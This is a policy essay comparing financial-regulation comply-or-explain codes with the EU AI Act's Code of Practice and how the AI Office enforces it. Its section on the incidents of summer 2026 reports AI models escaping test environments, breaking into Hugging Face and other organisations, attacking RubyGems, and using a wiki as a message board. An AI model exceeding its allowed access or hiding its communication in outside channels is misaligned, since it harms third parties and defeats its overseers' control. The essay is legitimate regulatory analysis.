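After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). National supervisors still do much of the day-to-day supervision, and the two authorities issue guidelines on how to apply EU law. Under Article 16(3) of the authorities' founding regulations, supervisors must "make every effort to comply" with these guidelines. Each supervisor has two months to confirm that it complies or intends to, and must give reasons if it refuses. According to the EBA, the two months begin once it has published the guidelines in all the EU's official languages. Refusals are public, but the EBA decides case by case whether to publish the reasons.

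The EBA did publish them for its guidelines on bankers' pay. EU law limits bonuses and makes banks pay part of them years later and part in shares, so that staff lose money if their risks turn out badly. The EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2016), as updated in April 2021, covers all 27 EU countries. Supervisors in 18 of them complied and two intended to. The other seven rejected some or all of the guidelines. Four of these objected to the same sub-paragraph, which barred listed banks from paying bonuses in "share-linked instruments" that track the share price instead of in actual shares.

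| Country | What its supervisor rejected | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The ban on share-linked pay; some rules on severance pay | The Danish translation of the EU directive allows share-linked pay |
| Germany | The ban on share-linked pay | The EBA itself wanted the law changed; banks would face costs for no real benefit |
| France | 19 of 326 paragraphs, including the ban | Some paragraphs go beyond the directive; small banks need exemptions |
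| Italy | Three points, including the ban and the bonus cap for some asset managers | Other countries already exempt asset managers; the rule on long-term bonuses is too strict |
| Luxembourg | The strict treatment of small banks | The directive allows lighter rules for them, and the European Commission had proposed restoring these |
| Slovakia | Apparently everything | The guidelines exceed the EBA's powers and intrude on national labour law |
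| Sweden | Several points, including reclaiming pay that staff already own | Swedish law does not allow it |

Most of these explanations are far more specific than those British companies gave. Germany's supervisor identified one sub-paragraph, pointed out that the EBA had recommended changing the directive behind it, and argued that banks should not have to redesign their pay schemes for the short time until that happened. The EU amended the directive in 2019 to allow share-linked pay at listed banks. The objectors were right about a flaw in the rule, although the EBA had noticed it before they refused to comply.

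Other reasons were less useful. Sweden's supervisor cannot change legislation, so its explanation is complete from its own point of view, but it leaves open why Sweden should keep the law as it is. The stated intentions of the two countries that "intended to comply" also look doubtful. Latvia had promised to finish by June 2019, but its entry was unchanged almost two years later. The Netherlands gave no date, more than four years after the guidelines took effect. According to a note to the table, a supervisor in this position counts as non-compliant unless the necessary legislation is under way.

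The list of refusals also changed. The National Law Review's *Seven EU Member States Opt Out of EBA Guidelines on Sound Remuneration* (2016) named Denmark, Germany, France, Slovakia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. By 2021 Finland complied and the UK had left the EU, but Luxembourg and Italy had joined the objectors. Italy's central bank explained that it had relaxed its rules partly to match those of other member states and remove an "uneven playing field". Italy thus departed from the guidelines partly because other countries had, much as OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model.

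The EBA does not judge any of these reasons in its table. A supervisor that refuses to comply suffers little beyond appearing on a public list alongside respected supervisors. The procedure therefore produces informative explanations but does little to penalize poor ones.

### Why a guideline still matters to a bank

French banks took one set of these guidelines seriously enough to challenge it in court. In 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products for ordinary customers. The French supervisor, the ACPR, announced in 2017 that it complied, and the French Banking Federation asked France's highest administrative court to annul the announcement. That court referred the case, C-911/19, to the EU Court of Justice.

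In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines had no binding legal effect, so nobody could bring an action to annul them directly. The court described the EBA's authority as "a power to exhort and to persuade". Supervisors may depart from the guidelines if they state their reasons. Financial firms must report whether they comply only if a guideline requires it.

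However, the court held that national courts must take such guidelines into account, and that the guidelines could lead supervisors to press firms to change their practices significantly. It therefore insisted that, when a national court referred the question, it would review strictly whether the EBA had stayed within its powers. It upheld these guidelines, although the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-911/19* (2021) had recommended the opposite.

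A supervisor's declaration that it will comply with guidelines can matter more to a bank than their legal status. According to the court's press release, *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-911/19* (2021), the ACPR's announcement made the guidelines applicable to every financial institution under its supervision. A French bank that ignored them would have to justify itself to the supervisor that had just endorsed them. The federation evidently did not regard the guidelines as harmless advice, since it brought another case against EBA guidelines after losing the first, according to Quelhas in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*.

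### How the Systemic Risk Board grades inaction

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, grades the explanations it receives. Its recommendations to governments and supervisors are not binding, but recipients must "act or explain", the ESRB's term for comply or explain.

The ESRB's handbook on assessing compliance (2016) grades recipients that act at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, where 1 means full compliance. A recipient that does nothing gets 1 if it has sufficiently explained its inaction and 0 if it has not. Sufficiently explained inaction therefore scores the same as full compliance and higher than partial compliance. A government that can't sufficiently explain its inaction could earn 0.25 instead of 0 by taking some token action.

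The ESRB asks each country to fill in a template, which at least two assessors grade. The assessors come mainly from national authorities and may not assess their own country. They look for gaps and contradictions, ask for more information and discuss their findings with the country. The ESRB's General Board makes the final decision. The assessors are competent and have time to do the work, but they might be lenient because they know that colleagues from other countries will one day grade their own government. The ESRB has no formal enforcement powers and relies on peer pressure and publicity. It still uses the procedure, most recently in a *Summary Compliance report* (2026) on preparing for cyber incidents.

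### The Dutch mortgage limit

Dutch home buyers can borrow the full price of a house. If prices then fall, these buyers owe more than the house is worth, and some may default or cut their spending sharply. The ESRB warned the Netherlands about its housing market in 2016, then issued a formal *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019). Among other things, it recommended that the Netherlands lower its limit on mortgages relative to the value of the house, make banks hold more capital against mortgages, and reform policies that encourage people to borrow too much.

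The Dutch authorities did the second and third but refused the first. The governing parties had agreed not to lower the limit because this could shut first-time buyers out of the market. The government added that it had already cut the limit from 106% to 100% in 2018, and that tax reforms and a 30-year repayment rule had also reduced the risk.

The ESRB published its final grades in *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023). Its assessors found the Dutch inaction on the mortgage limit "insufficiently explained" because the government had not shown that the housing market was safe enough without a lower limit. House prices had risen sharply, and the Dutch central bank considered banks and households particularly vulnerable to a fall. Dutch representatives repeated that affordable housing was a priority but did not dispute the assessors' conclusions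 about financial stability.

The Dutch explanation was quite good by the standards of the corporate codes, since it was specific and nobody suggested it was untrue. The ESRB rejected it because it concerned a different goal from the recommendation. A government may reasonably accept some financial risk so that young people can buy homes, and a body responsible only for financial stability is poorly placed to judge that choice. The same problem would arise if an AI safety authority had to assess a hospital's argument that it needed a new model quickly.

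Despite the refusal, the ESRB graded the Netherlands "largely compliant" overall. The three recommendations counted equally. On mortgage limits, the government scored nothing for content or proportionality but got an eighth of a point for reporting properly. It got full marks on the other two recommendations, so its overall score was (0.125 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.71, above the 0.65 minimum for "largely compliant". Two years earlier the Dutch grade had been "partially compliant". It rose without any change to the mortgage limit because the ESRB was now grading the other reforms for the first time.

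An average like this would be dangerous in an AI code. A developer could publish excellent documentation, report incidents promptly, skip the tests for biological weapons without a good reason, and still be rated largely compliant. A reviewer could avoid this by grading the most important provisions separately, so that good conduct elsewhere cannot raise their grade.

High grades also do not guarantee that a country has done enough. In February 2024 the ESRB (2024) rated Dutch and Swedish policies on housing risks as only partially sufficient, five months after grading Sweden fully compliant with its recommendations.

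### What expert reviewers noticed

The Danish case shows how closely the assessors read explanations. Denmark at first gave no answer on tightening its lending limits because it had only a caretaker government after an election. It later argued that house prices were falling and that its existing rules were suitable. The assessors pointed out that prices had begun to fall only after the period they were grading. The existing rules also predated the recommendation, so if they had been enough, the ESRB would have seen their effect before issuing it. Denmark's overall grade fell from largely compliant to partially compliant. A fund manager with several hundred annual reports to read would be unlikely to check dates like this.

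The ESRB accepts some refusals. In *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024), it judged that Germany had sufficiently explained its decision not to limit mortgages relative to house values, and it graded Germany fully compliant overall. By mid-2023, when the assessment period ended, German house prices had been falling for about a year, which made a new limit less urgent. In the six-country report that covered Denmark and the Netherlands, recipients took no action on four of 18 sub-recommendations, and the ESRB found two of those refusals sufficiently explained. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the assessors distinguished between reasons instead of treating every refusal as a failure.

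It is much less clear that a bad grade changes what governments do. Dutch ministers answer to voters, many of whom want to buy homes, and a bad grade from the ESRB does them very little harm. Several countries improved their grades between rounds, but they may have had other reasons to act.

Belgium offers better evidence that comply or explain can influence companies. The ESRB had recommended legally binding limits on risky mortgages. The National Bank of Belgium instead published numerical expectations, which have applied to banks and insurers since January 2020. Lenders that do not meet them must explain why, and those with at least €1 billion of Belgian mortgages must also file a compliance report approved by both their executives and their board of directors. The share of new loans that were very large relative to the home's value then fell considerably. The ESRB accepted Belgium's approach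 as largely compliant with its recommendation, even though the expectations were not legally binding.

Some of the fall may have come from Flanders abolishing a generous tax break for home buyers in early 2020, and loans to landlords still exceeded the central bank's tolerance in 2021. But the Belgian scheme had features that most corporate and AI codes lack. The expectations were numerical, so lenders could hardly claim to meet them by interpreting them loosely. The reviewer understood mortgages and already supervised the lenders. The ESRB had also advised Belgium to consider binding limits if lenders did not comply, which resembles how the Cadbury Committee threatened British boards with legislation.

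### The code for credit-rating agencies

The closest precedent for a comply-or-explain code for AI developers is one for credit-rating agencies, the companies that rate bonds. An agency grades borrowers by how likely it thinks they are to repay, with AAA as the safest grade. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business worldwide. A bond's issuer usually pays for the rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose the customer to a rival. In 2001 the agencies rated the energy company Enron as a relatively safe investment until days before it went bankrupt.

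The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of the world's securities regulators, responded with a code of conduct in December 2004. Each credit rating agency was to publish its own code and explain where and why it differed from IOSCO's, and how its approach still achieved the same aims. This was a true comply-or-explain provision, which none of the voluntary international AI codes contains. But IOSCO could not enforce it, and no equivalent of the British listing rule backed it.

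Some of the code's provisions were specific. Analysts should not discuss fees with the issuers they rate, for example, and their pay should not depend on how much revenue those issuers bring in. The provisions on quality were much vaguer. Agencies should use rigorous methods and devote enough resources to their work, but IOSCO did not specify how much loss a AAA bond should be able to withstand or how an agency should test its models.

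The early reviews were favourable. In 2006 the European Commission decided against new legislation, relying partly on IOSCO's code, and asked a committee of EU securities regulators to monitor the rating agencies. Around the end of that year, the committee reported that the codes of the three large agencies and a smaller one, DBRS, largely followed IOSCO's. It also found shortcomings, for example in how the agencies separated ratings from their other services. The committee relied mostly on what the agencies published and what they and their users told it.

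Meanwhile the agencies were giving AAA ratings to thousands of securities built from American mortgages, many of which had gone to people with poor credit. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

### Why following the code did not help

In 2008 staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the three rating agencies and found problems that earlier reviews had missed. All three restricted analysts from discussing fees but still let key people in the rating process take part in those discussions. The agencies had struggled to keep up with the number and complexity of the deals. They also did not always record why they departed from their own models. One regularly lowered its model's estimate of losses on a risky type of mortgage without documenting the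 reason.

John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang measured such departures in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans and bonds and divide them into slices with different levels of risk. One leading agency often adjusted its model's results upwards, and the deals it adjusted most were later downgraded more severely. Of the CDOs it rated AAA before April 2007, about 91% met only its own standard for AA, the next grade down.

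Each of those ratings departed from the agency's own standard, but IOSCO's code did not require an explanation for any of them. An agency had to explain only the differences between its written code and IOSCO's, whatever its analysts did on a particular deal. This is the best argument for requiring AI developers to make a declaration for each model, as the redrafted Hiroshima action would, instead of only publishing a general framework.

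A mistake at Moody's shows how a departure from IOSCO's code could stay hidden. In early 2007 its staff discovered that a coding error had inflated the model's ratings of a complex European product by 1.5 to 3.5 steps on its scale. The SEC later found that the rating committee chose not to downgrade the product, partly out of concern for Moody's reputation. The code allowed only factors relevant to the borrower's credit to influence a rating. The public learned of the error only in 2008, when the *Financial Times* reported it.

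The code also did not change the agencies' incentives. According to the Inquiry Commission, complex securities brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, up from 33% in 2000. Banks that arranged many such deals could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. Investors should have objected, but their own rules or their regulators' rules required many of them to buy highly rated bonds, so they relied on the rating instead of examining how the agency had reached it.

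When the US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its claims that its ratings were objective and independent, S&P's lawyers argued that these claims were "puffery" on which no reasonable investor would rely. The judge disagreed. In 2015, years after investors had lost their money, S&P paid about $1.4 billion to settle the federal and related state cases, without admitting that it had broken the law.

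Some of the bad ratings were honest mistakes. The agencies had little experience of house prices falling across the whole United States at once, and many analysts believed their models. A perfectly enforced code of conduct would have removed some of the pressure on them but would not have supplied the data they lacked on nationwide price falls.

### From code to law

IOSCO strengthened its code in May 2008, for instance by barring analysts from advising on the design of the products they rated. That month, the EU committee of securities regulators saw no evidence that regulation would have prevented the problems with mortgage ratings. It preferred a new international body that would properly review whether the agencies followed the code and "name and shame" those that fell short.

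The European Commission had lost patience with the code by then, and Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, called it a "toothless wonder". In November 2008, the Commission proposed a binding regulation, arguing that voluntary compliance with an unenforceable code was inadequate. The EU adopted the regulation in September 2009.

The regulation requires agencies to register before European financial institutions can use their ratings for regulatory purposes. It bans agencies from selling advice to the companies they rate, makes them rotate analysts and publish their methods, and allows a supervisor to withdraw their registration. It also forbids the authorities to interfere with the content of ratings, so that governments cannot pressure an agency that rates their debt poorly. ESMA has supervised the agencies directly since 2011. Unlike IOSCO, it can fine them, and in 2019 it fined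 Fitch about €5 million over conflicts of interest involving one of Fitch's shareholders.

Despite regulation, issuers still pay for most ratings and the same three agencies dominate. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that after the United States increased rating agencies' legal liability in 2010, the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic, much as companies protect themselves by writing vague explanations.

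### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier developers resemble the rating agencies in several ways that make relying on a voluntary code worrying. A few companies dominate, and their safety judgements rest on technical work that outsiders find hard to check. They lose business if they are stricter than their rivals. Their written policies can look sound while staff make lenient judgements about individual models. Counting published safety frameworks is therefore a poor test of developers' conduct, as comparing the agencies' codes was for EU regulators in 2006.

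Developers that decide whether their own models are safe have a worse conflict of interest than the credit rating agencies did. The agencies judged other companies' products, whereas these developers are more like banks rating their own bonds. The agencies' counterparts in AI are outside evaluators, who also depend on the companies they judge for their next contract. Developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, as banks did for ratings, unless someone else chooses the evaluator or developers have to disclose every evaluator they approached.

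Outsiders have some advantages with AI that they lacked with credit ratings. Independent researchers can test a model once it is released, while few investors could examine the thousands of mortgages behind a security. Developers also lack the guaranteed demand that rating agencies got from rules requiring highly rated bonds, though customers have rarely left a developer over safety.

Mistakes are easier to detect in credit ratings than in AI developers' safety judgements. Bonds either default or do not, so after a few years anyone could count the AAA securities that had failed and see that the ratings had been wrong. A developer's judgement that its model cannot help build a biological weapon may be wrong for years without consequences, because nobody capable has tried to use it for that. If someone does try, the first clear evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

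The timing of the EU's response is a poor model for AI. The EU legislated less than five years after IOSCO published its code, which is quick for such a technical subject, but the financial crisis came first. In 2006 the code helped persuade the Commission that it could wait. The EU later drew on many of the code's provisions when drafting the regulation, but by then investors already held most of the misrated securities.

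## The EU code for general-purpose AI and the providers that do not sign

For general-purpose AI models, the EU first passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then attached a voluntary code to it, whereas it regulated credit-rating agencies only after investors had lost money. Developers can meet the Act's duties by following the EU Code or by another method they can justify. Of the rules that bind frontier developers, this comes closest to comply or explain, but a developer needs a better reason for not following the Code than a British board needs for letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive.

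### What is binding and what is optional

The Act's duties fall on "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two.

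Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify how long an evaluation should last or who should carry it out.

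The Code supplies such details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter said in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, that they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

| Step | Optional or binding? |
|---|---|
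| Meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Binding |
| Signing the Code, in full or by chapter | Optional |
| Showing alternative means, for a provider that does not sign | Binding |
| Comparing those means with the Code in a gap analysis | Optional |
| Reporting those means to the AI Office before it asks | Expected, but the legal basis is unclear |
| Answering a formal request for information | Binding |

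The expectation that non-signatories report comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the Commission does not say why non-signatories would have to send in information unprompted. They gain little by withholding it, however, because the AI Office can formally request it. Article 101 of the Act caps the fine for ignoring a request at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same ceiling as for breaches of the duties themselves. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum at 1% of turnover, which does not match the Article.

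The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that only future European technical standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the Code does not prove that a provider complies. Until those standards exist, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers.

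A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission that its own method is adequate. If the British rule worked this way, Vistry's board would have had to show that its chief executive was as well supervised with the posts of chair and chief executive combined as with them separate.

### What a gap analysis would have to show

Paragraph 95 of the guidelines suggests that a non-signatory carry out a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the Code. For each difference, the provider would explain how its measure still meets the legal duty.

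For example, signatories should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act requires providers only to report "without undue delay". A non-signatory might set a deadline of eight days and explain that its engineers usually need a week to establish what the model did. The AI Office could accept or reject that explanation. If the provider had set no deadline, the comparison would show this.

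A gap analysis can also reveal whole subjects that a developer has left out of its safety framework. Signatories must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework that Meta published in February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta relied on that version, it would have to explain in its gap analysis what it did about manipulation and loss of control, or why its models posed no such risks. This is an advantage over California's approach, under which a developer mostly compares its conduct with its own framework.

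The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. These requests would make explaining more burdensome, even for a provider with an excellent alternative to the Code's measures. Some providers will presumably sign to avoid them, much as some British companies comply to avoid explaining. The Commission is unlikely to object, but it may learn less about better methods that the Code's drafters did not think of.

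According to the European Commission's page on how to submit documents, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, non-signatories send their reports through EU SEND, a confidential channel. No leading developer appears to have published a gap analysis, though some may have written one. Nobody outside the AI Office can tell whether a developer has produced a thorough analysis or none at all.

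### Steps that signatories can skip

Some measures in the Code are closer to true comply-or-explain. For example, the rule that outside evaluators should test each new model with systemic risk has two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

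- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk;
- the provider knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The developer in the earlier example that booked needless testing for a smaller model could have used this exception.

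The other exception is for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for instance with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The hypothetical developer of Model 4, whose evaluator withdrew six weeks before the release, might have qualified for this exception. But it would have had to prove how widely it had searched, and could not have used its customers' impatience as a justification.

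A signatory that relies on either exception must justify doing so in its Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time of release. The AI Office may let a provider acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the provider must still send an interim report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. These rules are clearer than those in most corporate codes because the drafters decided in advance which reasons are good enough.

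The provider still runs the comparison tests itself and judges what counts as a small difference. The Code also does not seem to stop a provider from using each model as the reference for a slightly stronger successor. After several such steps, the latest model could be considerably more capable than the last one that outsiders tested, although the provider would have to justify each step to the AI Office.

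Signatories may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same aim, but must explain how it does so. They may also skip the entire security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a more capable one is freely available.

The Code also addresses developers' habit of rewriting their own rules. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must check whether it has followed its safety framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. When it changes the framework, it must describe how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the change. California's law does not require a developer to explain departures. As in California, though, the duty to explain would probably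 not cover promises that a developer makes in a separate document.

The public sees less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information. The AI Office is therefore almost the only reviewer, and the system depends heavily on how well it does that job.

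### Who signed and who refused

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. One version of the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Another names 28, but the additional names are mostly little-known organisations. Neither version includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other major Chinese developer.

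Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. A signature therefore does not necessarily mean agreement, and the safest interpretation is that the company preferred signing to not signing.

Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported a company statement that supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Outlook Business (2025) similarly reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Article 53 still requires the company to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, so it has to show by alternative means that it does.

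Meta refused to sign any chapter of the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of frontier AI in Europe. In May 2026, Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

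Meta's complaint about scope has some basis. Signatories promise, for example, not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. Neither commitment appears in Article 55. A company that objects to such extras is using the alternative route as the EU intended. However, in his short public statement, Kaplan did not identify which measures he thought went too far or describe what Meta would do instead. By the standards the Commission recommends for corporate governance, he gave a reason but little explanation. Meta may have given the AI Office a much better explanation.

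A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping its model off the EU market. Orrick notes that if a developer clearly excludes distribution in the EU, a company that later builds the model into a product for the EU may become the provider instead. Meta similarly used its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 to deny people and companies based in the EU the rights to models that handle images. Excluding the EU protects a developer from the Act's duties, but the developer gives up European customers, and Europeans are still exposed to any harm the model causes from elsewhere.

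### The incidents of summer 2026

The Act's duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Days before the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The leaders of the drafting group had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

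The unit faced an early test in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported in a headline that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be about how promptly it did so. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

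Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports more cases that emerged in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software package repository.

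The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that day that it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order". He said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, the first time it had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. But Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report on the wiki had arrived. According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI, as a signatory, had five days to report it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the report was late without knowing when it arrived.

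### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then and took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to be ready.

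Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the two sets of requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one set, the EU asked some developers of the most advanced models how they kept people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, how they used outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published their training summaries in the required form or had not answered informal questions.

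Virkkunen explained that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Informal cooperation therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as a signature in the choice of recipients. More than 30 companies received requests, so some of them must have been non-signatories unless the list of signatories has grown. But the Commission has not published the names, so outsiders cannot check whether non-signatories get more questions, which is the warning in paragraph 95.

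OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had nevertheless demanded information from them after the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether the AI Office sent the requests in August or later.

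By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as that month. The Commission had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a finding that either company had broken the Act.

| Subject | Public | Confidential or undisclosed |
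|---|---|---|
| Recipients | OpenAI and Anthropic, from press reports | Nearly all the others |
| Questions | The main topics | The exact wording |
| Replies | OpenAI and Anthropic have replied | What they wrote |
| OpenAI's report on the wiki | It had arrived by 7 September | The date it arrived and its contents |
| Non-signatories' alternative means | The channel for filing them | Who has filed and what they wrote |

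Secrecy protects trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and the Commission must by law respect it. But the names of the companies and the dates of their reports would rarely help anyone attack a model. If the Commission published a yearly count of the alternative means it had accepted and rejected, with its general reasons, other developers could learn what a good explanation looks like instead of having to guess, as they do now.

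In one respect, the episode supports the EU's design. Two companies offered explanations, and the AI Office, a public authority, judged them inadequate and used a legal power to demand more. Investors in a British company can reject a weak explanation, but they cannot threaten the board with a fine if it refuses to answer further questions. So far, the AI Office has only asked for more information, and it is too early to tell whether its requests have changed how either company tests its models.

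### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If a model breaks into another company's system while its developer is still testing it, the developer could say that the Act does not yet apply.

Article 55 counts against this argument because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That wording was probably meant for planned trials, not for a model that reaches the real world by accident, but a developer would find it awkward to argue that an attack on Hugging Face was purely a laboratory matter. The exclusion would be much harder to invoke for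 a model that customers were already using when the incident happened.

Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so the lawyers' argument would affect them less if the AI Office only wanted them to keep their promises. But the Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the law, and a signatory can leave the Code. If the EU Court of Justice eventually accepted the lawyers' argument, the Commission would have no binding rule to support its questions about how developers contain unreleased models, and the Code would be little more than a pledge for these incidents.

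### What happened when platforms left the disinformation code

The EU has tried a similar design for online platforms. Its disinformation code, which platforms and other organisations strengthened in 2022, contains voluntary commitments on matters such as fact-checking and political advertising. The Digital Services Act (DSA) separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Recital 104 of the DSA adds that the Commission could consider a platform's refusal "without proper explanations" to take part in such a code when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

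This is a weak form of comply or explain. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, and under this one the refusal only "could" count. The AI Act is stronger because its articles require a non-signatory to show that it complies by other means.

Some platforms left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation or dropped commitments under it. Twitter, now X, quit in 2023. In January 2025, Google told the Commission it would drop its fact-checking commitments because adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services". It also argued that its existing moderation had worked well during the 2024 elections. Democracy Reporting International, a research organisation in Berlin, counted 31% fewer commitments from the large platforms and search engines at the start of 2025 than in 2022.

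Platforms reduced their commitments under the disinformation code when the Commission was about to make it an official code of conduct under the DSA. That change took effect in July 2025, and from then on independent auditors would check each year whether the largest platforms kept their commitments. Some platforms had other reasons to cut back, including a change of political mood in the United States, but the prospect of an audit probably also encouraged platforms to commit to less.

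None of them was visibly penalised for it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for deceptive blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and failing to give researchers adequate access to data. The decision did not penalise X for leaving the EU's disinformation code. The refusal could still count against a platform in other cases, and the fine shows that leaving a code does not protect a platform from the law behind it.

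Something similar could happen to the AI Code. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign the new version. Signatories could decline a stricter version, but the AI Act limits what they would gain by doing so. Articles 53 and 55 would still apply, and the AI Office could ask why a measure the company had followed for two years was no longer necessary. A developer would struggle to answer that with boilerplate. Platforms could drop individual commitments and remain signatories, whereas AI providers can only opt out of whole chapters, which makes it harder for them to withdraw unnoticed.

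### When a fine is large enough to matter

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and would have to spend $150 million to meet its duties properly (both figures are invented). The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Assuming that explaining costs nothing, the fine deters the developer only if it thinks the chance of paying it is above 25% (150 ÷ 600).

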